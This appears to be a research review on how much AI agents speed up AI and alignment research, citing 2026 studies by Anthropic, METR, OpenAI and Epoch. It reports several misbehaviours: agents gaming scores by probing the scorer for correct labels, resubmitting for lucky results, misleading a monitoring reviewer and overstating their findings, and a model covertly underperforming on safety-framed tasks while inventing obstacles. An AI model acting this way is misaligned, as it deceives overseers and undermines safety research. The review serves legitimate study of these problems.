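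The median respondent to Anthropic's March 2026 survey of its research staff reported four times as much output on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. If that meant a labour speedup of four, research would go about 2.15 times as fast by Greenblatt's formula. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall AI progress would go about 1.75 times as fast (2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3).

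He thought this very unlikely. He guessed that the labour speedup was 1.55, which by his formula makes research about 1.27 times as fast. If he came to believe the figure of four, he would tentatively cut his median forecast for the time until fully automated coding from four years to about 1.3 years. He complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it ran the survey. Anthropic later gave more details and wrote that it expected the true figure to be somewhat lower than four.

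Greenblatt also disputed Anthropic's interpretation of the number. The company had estimated that doubling overall progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it observed. If the observed uplift was fourfold, the required uplift would be 40-fold, whereas Greenblatt thought about fivefold would be enough. Their thresholds for alarm would then differ by a factor of eight, though Anthropic may not have meant its survey figure so literally.

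Laboratories are also acquiring more computing power, which speeds up research separately from any help AI gives researchers. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies the pace of research by about 1.6 a year. If computing power grew eightfold while researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go about five times as fast. AI's help to researchers would account for only a factor of two, so a company watching for an AI-driven doubling would have only just reached its threshold.

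### Has overall progress doubled?

Anthropic watches for a sustained doubling of its overall pace that it can attribute to AI. In April 2026 it judged that it was "well short" of one, and that the acceleration came mainly from carrying out engineering work rather than better research judgement. An uplift of 2.83 is consistent with that judgement, but Anthropic hadn't published its method, so Kwa couldn't check the claim.

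Anthropic's later statements were similar at first. In June, it placed Mythos 5 on the expected trend, and in July, it wrote that Opus 5 did not cross the threshold.

By August, Anthropic was less certain than its public report suggested. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the public version as saying that AI had sped up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version that METR read put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed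 the threshold.

In its own assessment, published in November, METR measured progress using Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

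If AI was responsible for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas together give a speedup of 1.77 times for research. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because METR measured model capabilities, which also depend on the size of training runs, and its baseline period included some help from AI.

Lorica notes that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) looks instead at the compute used for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more chips, since each idea is worth more when someone can test it.

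Suppose Anthropic increased labour and computing power by the same factor. Greenblatt's formula then assigns 55% of the credit to labour and 45% to computing power, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Without the additional chips, AI would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The calculation assumes Anthropic could expand its experiments as fast as its researchers improved. If chips were hard to get, or if Anthropic had to take them from paying customers, its experiments would have expanded less and more of the credit would go to AI. Tadepalli infers the expansion from Anthropic's incentives, not from records of its chips.

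The newest models have not changed Anthropic's official position. In September, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1's effect on its internal research was in line with current trends and that the model was well below the level of its human researchers. When it released Mythos 5.2 in November, it again did not declare the threshold crossed. Mowshowitz (2026) objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's figure of 1.9. Anthropic's decision is defensible because the part due to AI is slightly less than a doubling on METR's central estimates, but the interval extends well above two. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

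### What changes for alignment research

All these figures come from AI development in general, and nobody seems to have published comparable ones for alignment teams. The formulas can at least show what would make the answer different. If *a* is the exponent on labour, Kwa's and Greenblatt's steps combine into one:

overall research speedup = M^(β × a)

Alignment research may depend less on computing power, which would raise *a*. Theorists need almost none, and many experiments use small models. But alignment researchers may also have spent less of their time coding and more on deciding what to measure and interpreting the results, which would lower β. The table shows the effect of both changes when M is 8, using an illustrative exponent of 0.8 and coding share of a quarter.

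| Exponent on labour | Coding took half the time | Coding took a quarter of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 2.30 | 1.52 |

In this example, the extra judgement outweighs the saving in computing power, so alignment research speeds up less than capabilities research (1.52 against 1.77). With other numbers, alignment research could speed up more. If only 2.5 times as much of the code is useful, as Rush suggested, all four figures fall to between 1.1 and 1.5.

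The elasticity may differ too. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and AI is very good at this. More experiments can then make up for a shortage of good ideas, as they can in alignment research whose results can be scored. But if a researcher doesn't know whether her test measures honesty, she won't find out by running it on 50 more models. Code and judgement are then close to perfect complements, like Kwa's left and right shoes. If coding took a quarter of her time, faster coding could speed up her work by a factor of at most 1.33.

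A team that needs less computing power can also still get too little, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found. A company that follows Tadepalli's reasoning gives more chips to whoever can use them most profitably. Suppose an alignment team's researchers become 2.83 times as productive but the team loses half its computing power. By Greenblatt's formula, its research goes only 1.3 times as fast, compared with 2.83 times if its computing power grows along with its productivity. The amount of computing power a team gets can therefore matter more than the quality of its coding agents, though it matters less for a team that mostly does theory.

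So far AI has been assumed to help only with coding. When coding is a small part of the job, even modest help with the rest raises overall productivity a lot. A researcher who spent a quarter of her time coding and now produces eight times as much code has an uplift of 1.68. If AI also made her 1.3 times as productive at everything else, her uplift would be 2.05. To get the same gain from coding alone, she would have to produce more than 17 times as much code as before.

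## How well AI does alignment research on its own

If AI only writes code, a researcher's own thinking time soon limits how fast she can work. To go much faster, she needs AI that also comes up with ideas, designs tests and interprets the results. In 2026 several groups tested this by giving agents whole research projects. The agents did very well on some and badly on others. They may succeed where the ideas are easy, which would leave the essential part of alignment research to people for now. Another possibility is that they succeed wherever progress is easy to score, however hard the ideas, in which case people can hand over more of the work by inventing better scores.

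### Learning from a weak teacher

Wen and colleagues gave their automated alignment researchers the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a small model stands in for people and teaches a larger, more capable one. The small model labels a set of training examples, many of them incorrectly, and the agents have to find a training method that lets the larger model outperform the small one. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is 0 if the larger model does no better than the small one and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

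In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours and costing about $18,000 in computing and model fees. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach at most 80%, the researchers' score would mean 64.6% accuracy and the agents' 79.4%.

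This isn't enough to calculate a task speedup, because nobody knows how long the two people would have needed to reach 0.97. The agents also had an easier task, since they could invent and combine methods as they liked, while the people tuned other people's published methods. Even at twelve hours a day, two people would have worked only 168 hours in that week, about a fifth of the agents' total.

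Still, the agents did more than adjust settings. They succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One of their methods scored each training example partly by whether its label matched those of nearby examples in the strong model's internal representation. Training the strong model on only the higher-scoring half gave a PGR of 0.75. Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, and a few alien. They say they spent far less time understanding and checking the methods than they would have spent thinking of them. That supports Leike's claim that checking research is easier than doing it, at least when a score has already picked out the methods worth checking.

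### What people supplied

Humans did a good deal of conceptual work before the agents started. Earlier researchers had turned a vague worry about supervising smarter systems into an experiment with a numerical result. Wen and colleagues picked two models with a large gap between them, wrote code for the existing methods, and put substantial effort into datasets that would be hard to game. Anthropic said it had deliberately chosen a problem "unusually well-suited to automation", because it has a single objective measure of success.

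People also gave each agent a different, rather vague starting point, such as trying interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, or giving some training examples more weight than others. Without these hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR of a little under 0.69, almost three times the human baseline. If that comparison is reliable, a few sentences from a person accounted for much of the remaining gain. The agents did worse with more detailed guidance, whether they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

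The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On a mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. On a coding task, where the model had to judge whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program against tests.

Another trick exploited the scoring system. An agent could submit predictions as often as it liked and receive a PGR each time. If it changed a single prediction and the PGR went up, the new prediction was correct. Agents used this to find the correct labels for the five test examples they were least sure of. None of the researchers had foreseen any of these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped them only when the limit was about ten for hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more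 carefully.

Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. But even honest agents chose methods by their scores on the test data, so 0.97 probably overstates their performance somewhat.

Wen and colleagues ran a fairer test by trying the two best methods from the chatbot task on mathematics and coding, retuning the settings without changing the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on coding. It relied on the strong model's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

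Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system Anthropic uses to train its products. The method estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example and corrects doubtful labels using the strong model's own leanings. It improved the result by half a percentage point, which is within the noise, because Sonnet's leanings were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect they measured those leanings too crudely, by having the model answer with a single letter. Since they also tried only one method, this is weak evidence that the agents' methods can't transfer. But there is no evidence yet that the gain from 0.23 to 0.97 helped align any model that people use.

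### Ten failures and a set of benchmarks

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested agents on a broader range of problems. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and jailbreaks, in small models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, a group of agents first surveyed the published research. Five more agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. The agents shared their results and code, but couldn't copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

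The score for each failure combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result a method closed. They then took the geometric mean, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is about 57%, but the geometric mean, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, is 40%. If the method closes none of the gap on the third, its score is zero.

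By Anthropic's account, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, with the lowest figure for sycophancy. On all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. These methods also improved behaviour in nearly all the automated audits.

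These results depended on which benchmarks people chose. When Chen and colleagues gave a team only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in a document the model reads), the best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%). They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents and gave each team a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but the winning methods made almost no difference on average on benchmarks the teams hadn't seen.

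The same agents, with the same freedom to think, produced either a real fix or a useless one depending on how they were scored. Somebody had to know that one jailbreak benchmark wasn't enough and find several that tested the same weakness in different ways. Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each benchmark before accepting it. People still did this work, which is stage 2 of the project described at the start.

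A higher score also meant little past a certain point. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods at different ranks. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

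Nearly all of the improvement came by the middle of the ranking. Chen and colleagues don't know whether the benchmarks could yield no further improvement, the small models could not get much safer, or the gains were continuing too slowly to detect. If the benchmarks were the limit, a faster agent would only have reached the same plateau sooner.

The model's scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, and with five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could go unnoticed. A company may not find it worth releasing a model that deceives less but follows instructions noticeably worse.

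### One attempt against 150

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30 in all. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the researchers' ideas were each tried once, and the researchers never saw the results, so they couldn't fix a setting that was slightly off. The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and kept the best, and the best of 150 noisy results will look better than it is. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison and that researchers at leading laboratories, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

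For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea were nearly the same. Both trained the model to give the answer it would have given without pressure, using its own answers as examples. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods rather than contradict everything. The human version concentrated on questions where the model had given in to pressure. The agent's advantage seems to have been the chance to find out what worked, rather than a deeper understanding.

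Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas would help the agents. They started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. In a further test on jailbreaks, each of the five agents on a team started with a different human idea. The team began with more variety but lost it within about 20 methods and did no better in the end.

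This result seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different starting points helped a lot. Among other differences, Chen and colleagues used a newer model and gave every agent a survey of the literature, so their agents may already have known what the researchers would have told them. The published methods were good enough starting points for these failures, and almost all the agents converged on one or two of them. The result is good evidence that current agents don't need a person to suggest methods for a well-studied problem with a good way to score results, but it doesn't show that they could have decided which problems were worth scoring.

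The agents appeared to cheat less than in April. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, it made training examples that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the AI system that reviewed its plans. Some runs involved more than one of these. No cheating method became a reported result. However, the monitor was itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and it relied on the agents openly writing down what they were doing.

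### Larger models

The August study also produced the most practical result so far. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the automated audit. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

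Anthropic described this solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure, but that figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went. Sonnet's target was the same audit that produced the 65%, and Chen and colleagues warn that the finding covers only the ten failures, not alignment as a whole. Even so, a weaker model got close to the results of a company's full alignment training on those failures in two and a half days, which the April experiment gave little reason to expect.

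Chen and colleagues ran twelve agents for a week on two other large models. An aligned model should refuse harmful requests, but the easiest way to look safe is to refuse harmless ones too, so they rejected any method that made a model refuse more harmless requests than before. On the smaller model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 and the best rejected one scored 48.0. Without this rule, the agents would have reported more than twice as much progress and delivered a worse model. Of all 73 rejections, 69 involved excessive refusals.

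Extra time didn't always help either. On the larger model, the best method appeared 80 hours before the end of the week, and none of the next 112 attempts improved on it.

Chen and colleagues expect this kind of research to slow down as it takes on harder failures. Sycophancy shows up within a few messages, but other failures may appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days. If each test took three days instead of half an hour, 150 tests divided among five agents would take 90 days, compared with less than two in the study. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will work, so that agents can skip the rest. They also share Griffin's concern that capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, may get ahead of alignment research.

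### A question without a score

At about the same time, another group gave Claude Opus 4.8, the model in the August study, a different kind of task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. Because the papers weren't public, the agents couldn't look up the answers. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the agents' papers.

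One of these was alignment research from the UK's AI Security Institute on the "personas" that language models seem to adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a certain type of model receives data that no longer resembles its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and money for chips.

Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". He had forecast that strategic judgement and formalisation would remain bottlenecks.

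The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, so the engineering was not the problem. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human authors, so they could think of reasonable ideas.

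The agents' judgement failed midway through the project. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results and abandoned the ideas within ten hours. The personas agent stopped exploring after five of its planned 42 hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much was left.

The agents also received plenty of criticism. Another copy of the model reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance, and its objections overlapped a good deal with the human reviewers'. When told that their data couldn't support a conclusion, the agents mostly added caveats until the claims were narrow enough to be true, whereas a human researcher might have collected better data or started again. They also treated a fatal flaw as one item in a long list of complaints.

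This is close to a direct test of the question about scoring, because the same model did so well on the ten failures. There, the agent got a score after every half hour of training and could use it to decide whether to continue. In the open-ended project, it had to judge for itself whether the idea or the test of it was bad. The comparison is imperfect because the August agents worked in teams and had special tools, and because "better than the untrained model" is a lower bar than "good enough for a leading conference". The study by Kirgis and colleagues also covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

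Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can recognise bad research, developers might use them to train better researchers. But they can't confirm that the reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

Their results also describe the models of mid-2026. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had newer models do the kinds of work that Epoch AI's staff do, including planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% against the standards Epoch applies to people. That average also covers jobs such as graphic design, so it is weak evidence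 of how well the models plan research.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly, by testing individual decisions. *When AI builds itself* describes a review of real sessions in which Anthropic's researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. Anthropic found 129 moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

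Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview won 64%.

But these were moments at which the person was already known to have chosen badly. As a check on the judge, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Whether a researcher should follow the AI's suggestions therefore depends on how often she goes wrong. If x is the share of her decisions that are wrong turns, the AI's suggestion is better in this share of cases:

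0.64x + 0.20(1 − x)

This exceeds one half only when x is above about 0.68. On these numbers, a researcher who takes a wrong turn less than two thirds of the time would do worse by always taking the AI's advice. The calculation assumes that every decision is equally important and that both sets of moments are typical, and either assumption may be wrong. A researcher who can tell good suggestions from bad ones could still benefit from asking the AI and then deciding for herself.

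The 13-point gain in five months also means the figure may already be out of date. Anthropic thinks research taste may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

### A score is not always enough

With one exception, agents so far have succeeded when they had a score to improve and failed when they didn't. The exception is a test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, where Owen and Bye (2026) gave agents a clear score and they still failed.

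GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new way of training a language model after its initial training, and it had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those from a method people recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had not seen the paper on that method and couldn't use the internet. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time.

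After an adjustment for how much it slowed training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and it seemed to come from older methods that Sol already had. Fable's method failed to improve performance. Both models then reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and their reports made the results look more impressive and original than they were, so somebody had to check every claim. Even when the score is clear, an agent like this can take up a researcher's time because she has to work out whether the score went up for the right reason.

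Lack of computing power doesn't seem to explain the failure. In the August study, 150 half-hour attempts took only about 75 hours of chip time per failure. More likely, the August agents had an easier starting point. Chen and colleagues had picked small models with plenty of room to improve, and combining published methods was enough. On Epoch AI's task, the baseline already included the published methods, so the agents needed something better.

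Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar when it had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no agent produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques behind the best results all resembled published ones.

Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, appeared to know the human method on Epoch AI's task from its training. It rebuilt part of that method and got the highest score, but still fell short of the original.

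This evidence suggests that agents' success also depends on how conceptually easy the problem is. Agents can search for solutions when there is a good way to score them, and in machine learning they have mostly found new combinations of known techniques.

### A new idea that a computer could check

AI has gone beyond that in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many practical problems, such as finding the best way to divide up a network, are too hard to solve exactly, so people use methods that get reasonably close. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, even slightly improving on the standard methods is as hard as solving them exactly. In *The Mathocalypse*, Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a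 completely new construction.

The difficulty of this proof was essential complexity by Brooks's definition, because no programming language or faster computer would have removed it. Experts had tried for years to find it. The proof is evidence against the view that AI can only help with the accidental part of research.

The proof also came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Lean rejects a false proof however many times it is run, so a system can try many wrong ideas and still identify a right one. Scores in machine learning are noisy, and in all three experiments where researchers looked for this behavior, agents tried to get a better score by chance by running the same thing again.

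That helps alignment research where somebody has turned the problem into a precise statement. Mathematicians had stated the Unique Games Conjecture exactly long before AI proved it. Nobody has stated "this model will not deceive people" in a form that Lean could check, and a proof based on a bad definition of deception would be correct but of little use. The proof does show that the difficulty of the ideas is no longer a sufficient reason to expect that people will have to do the work. This conclusion doesn't extend to tasks that are both conceptually hard and hard to check, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a more capable model. The personas paper, which an agent wrote, is a small example of such a task, with much less at stake than in a safety assessment.

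### Less work when the work is for safety

All these comparisons assume that an agent tries equally hard at every kind of research. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its model GPT-6 Astra did not. Staff had noticed the model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, framed as either safety or capabilities research. It completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as capabilities research and about 10% when it was framed as safety research, without saying that it was holding back.

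The tasks were deliberately matched, so neither conceptual difficulty nor scoring can explain this gap. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some safety research involves making a model behave badly, for example by teaching it to evade a monitor so that researchers can build a better one. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

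A gap like this would make alignment research speed up less than capabilities research even if both used the same model. Suppose that people in each field complete 100 pieces of work a month without AI. If agents add 160 pieces in capabilities and 100 in alignment, in proportion to the gap, capabilities output rises 2.6-fold and alignment output only doubles. Cotton-Barratt is still right that the two kinds of experiment call for nearly the same abilities, but agents with those abilities may complete more work in one field than in the other.

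The hidden part of the problem may do more harm than the missing items. OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to notice the behaviour. When an agent reports that an idea doesn't work, a researcher normally drops it. If the agent may not have tried, she has to repeat the experiment or risk abandoning a good idea. She can't tell from the score, because a half-hearted attempt and a bad idea both produce a low one.

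OpenAI found essentially no gap in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, so the gap isn't inherent to AI researchers, and better training may remove it. But a laboratory can't estimate how much faster its alignment research will go by measuring its agents on capabilities work. It has to test each new model on alignment tasks and compare the results with those on matched tasks from other areas.
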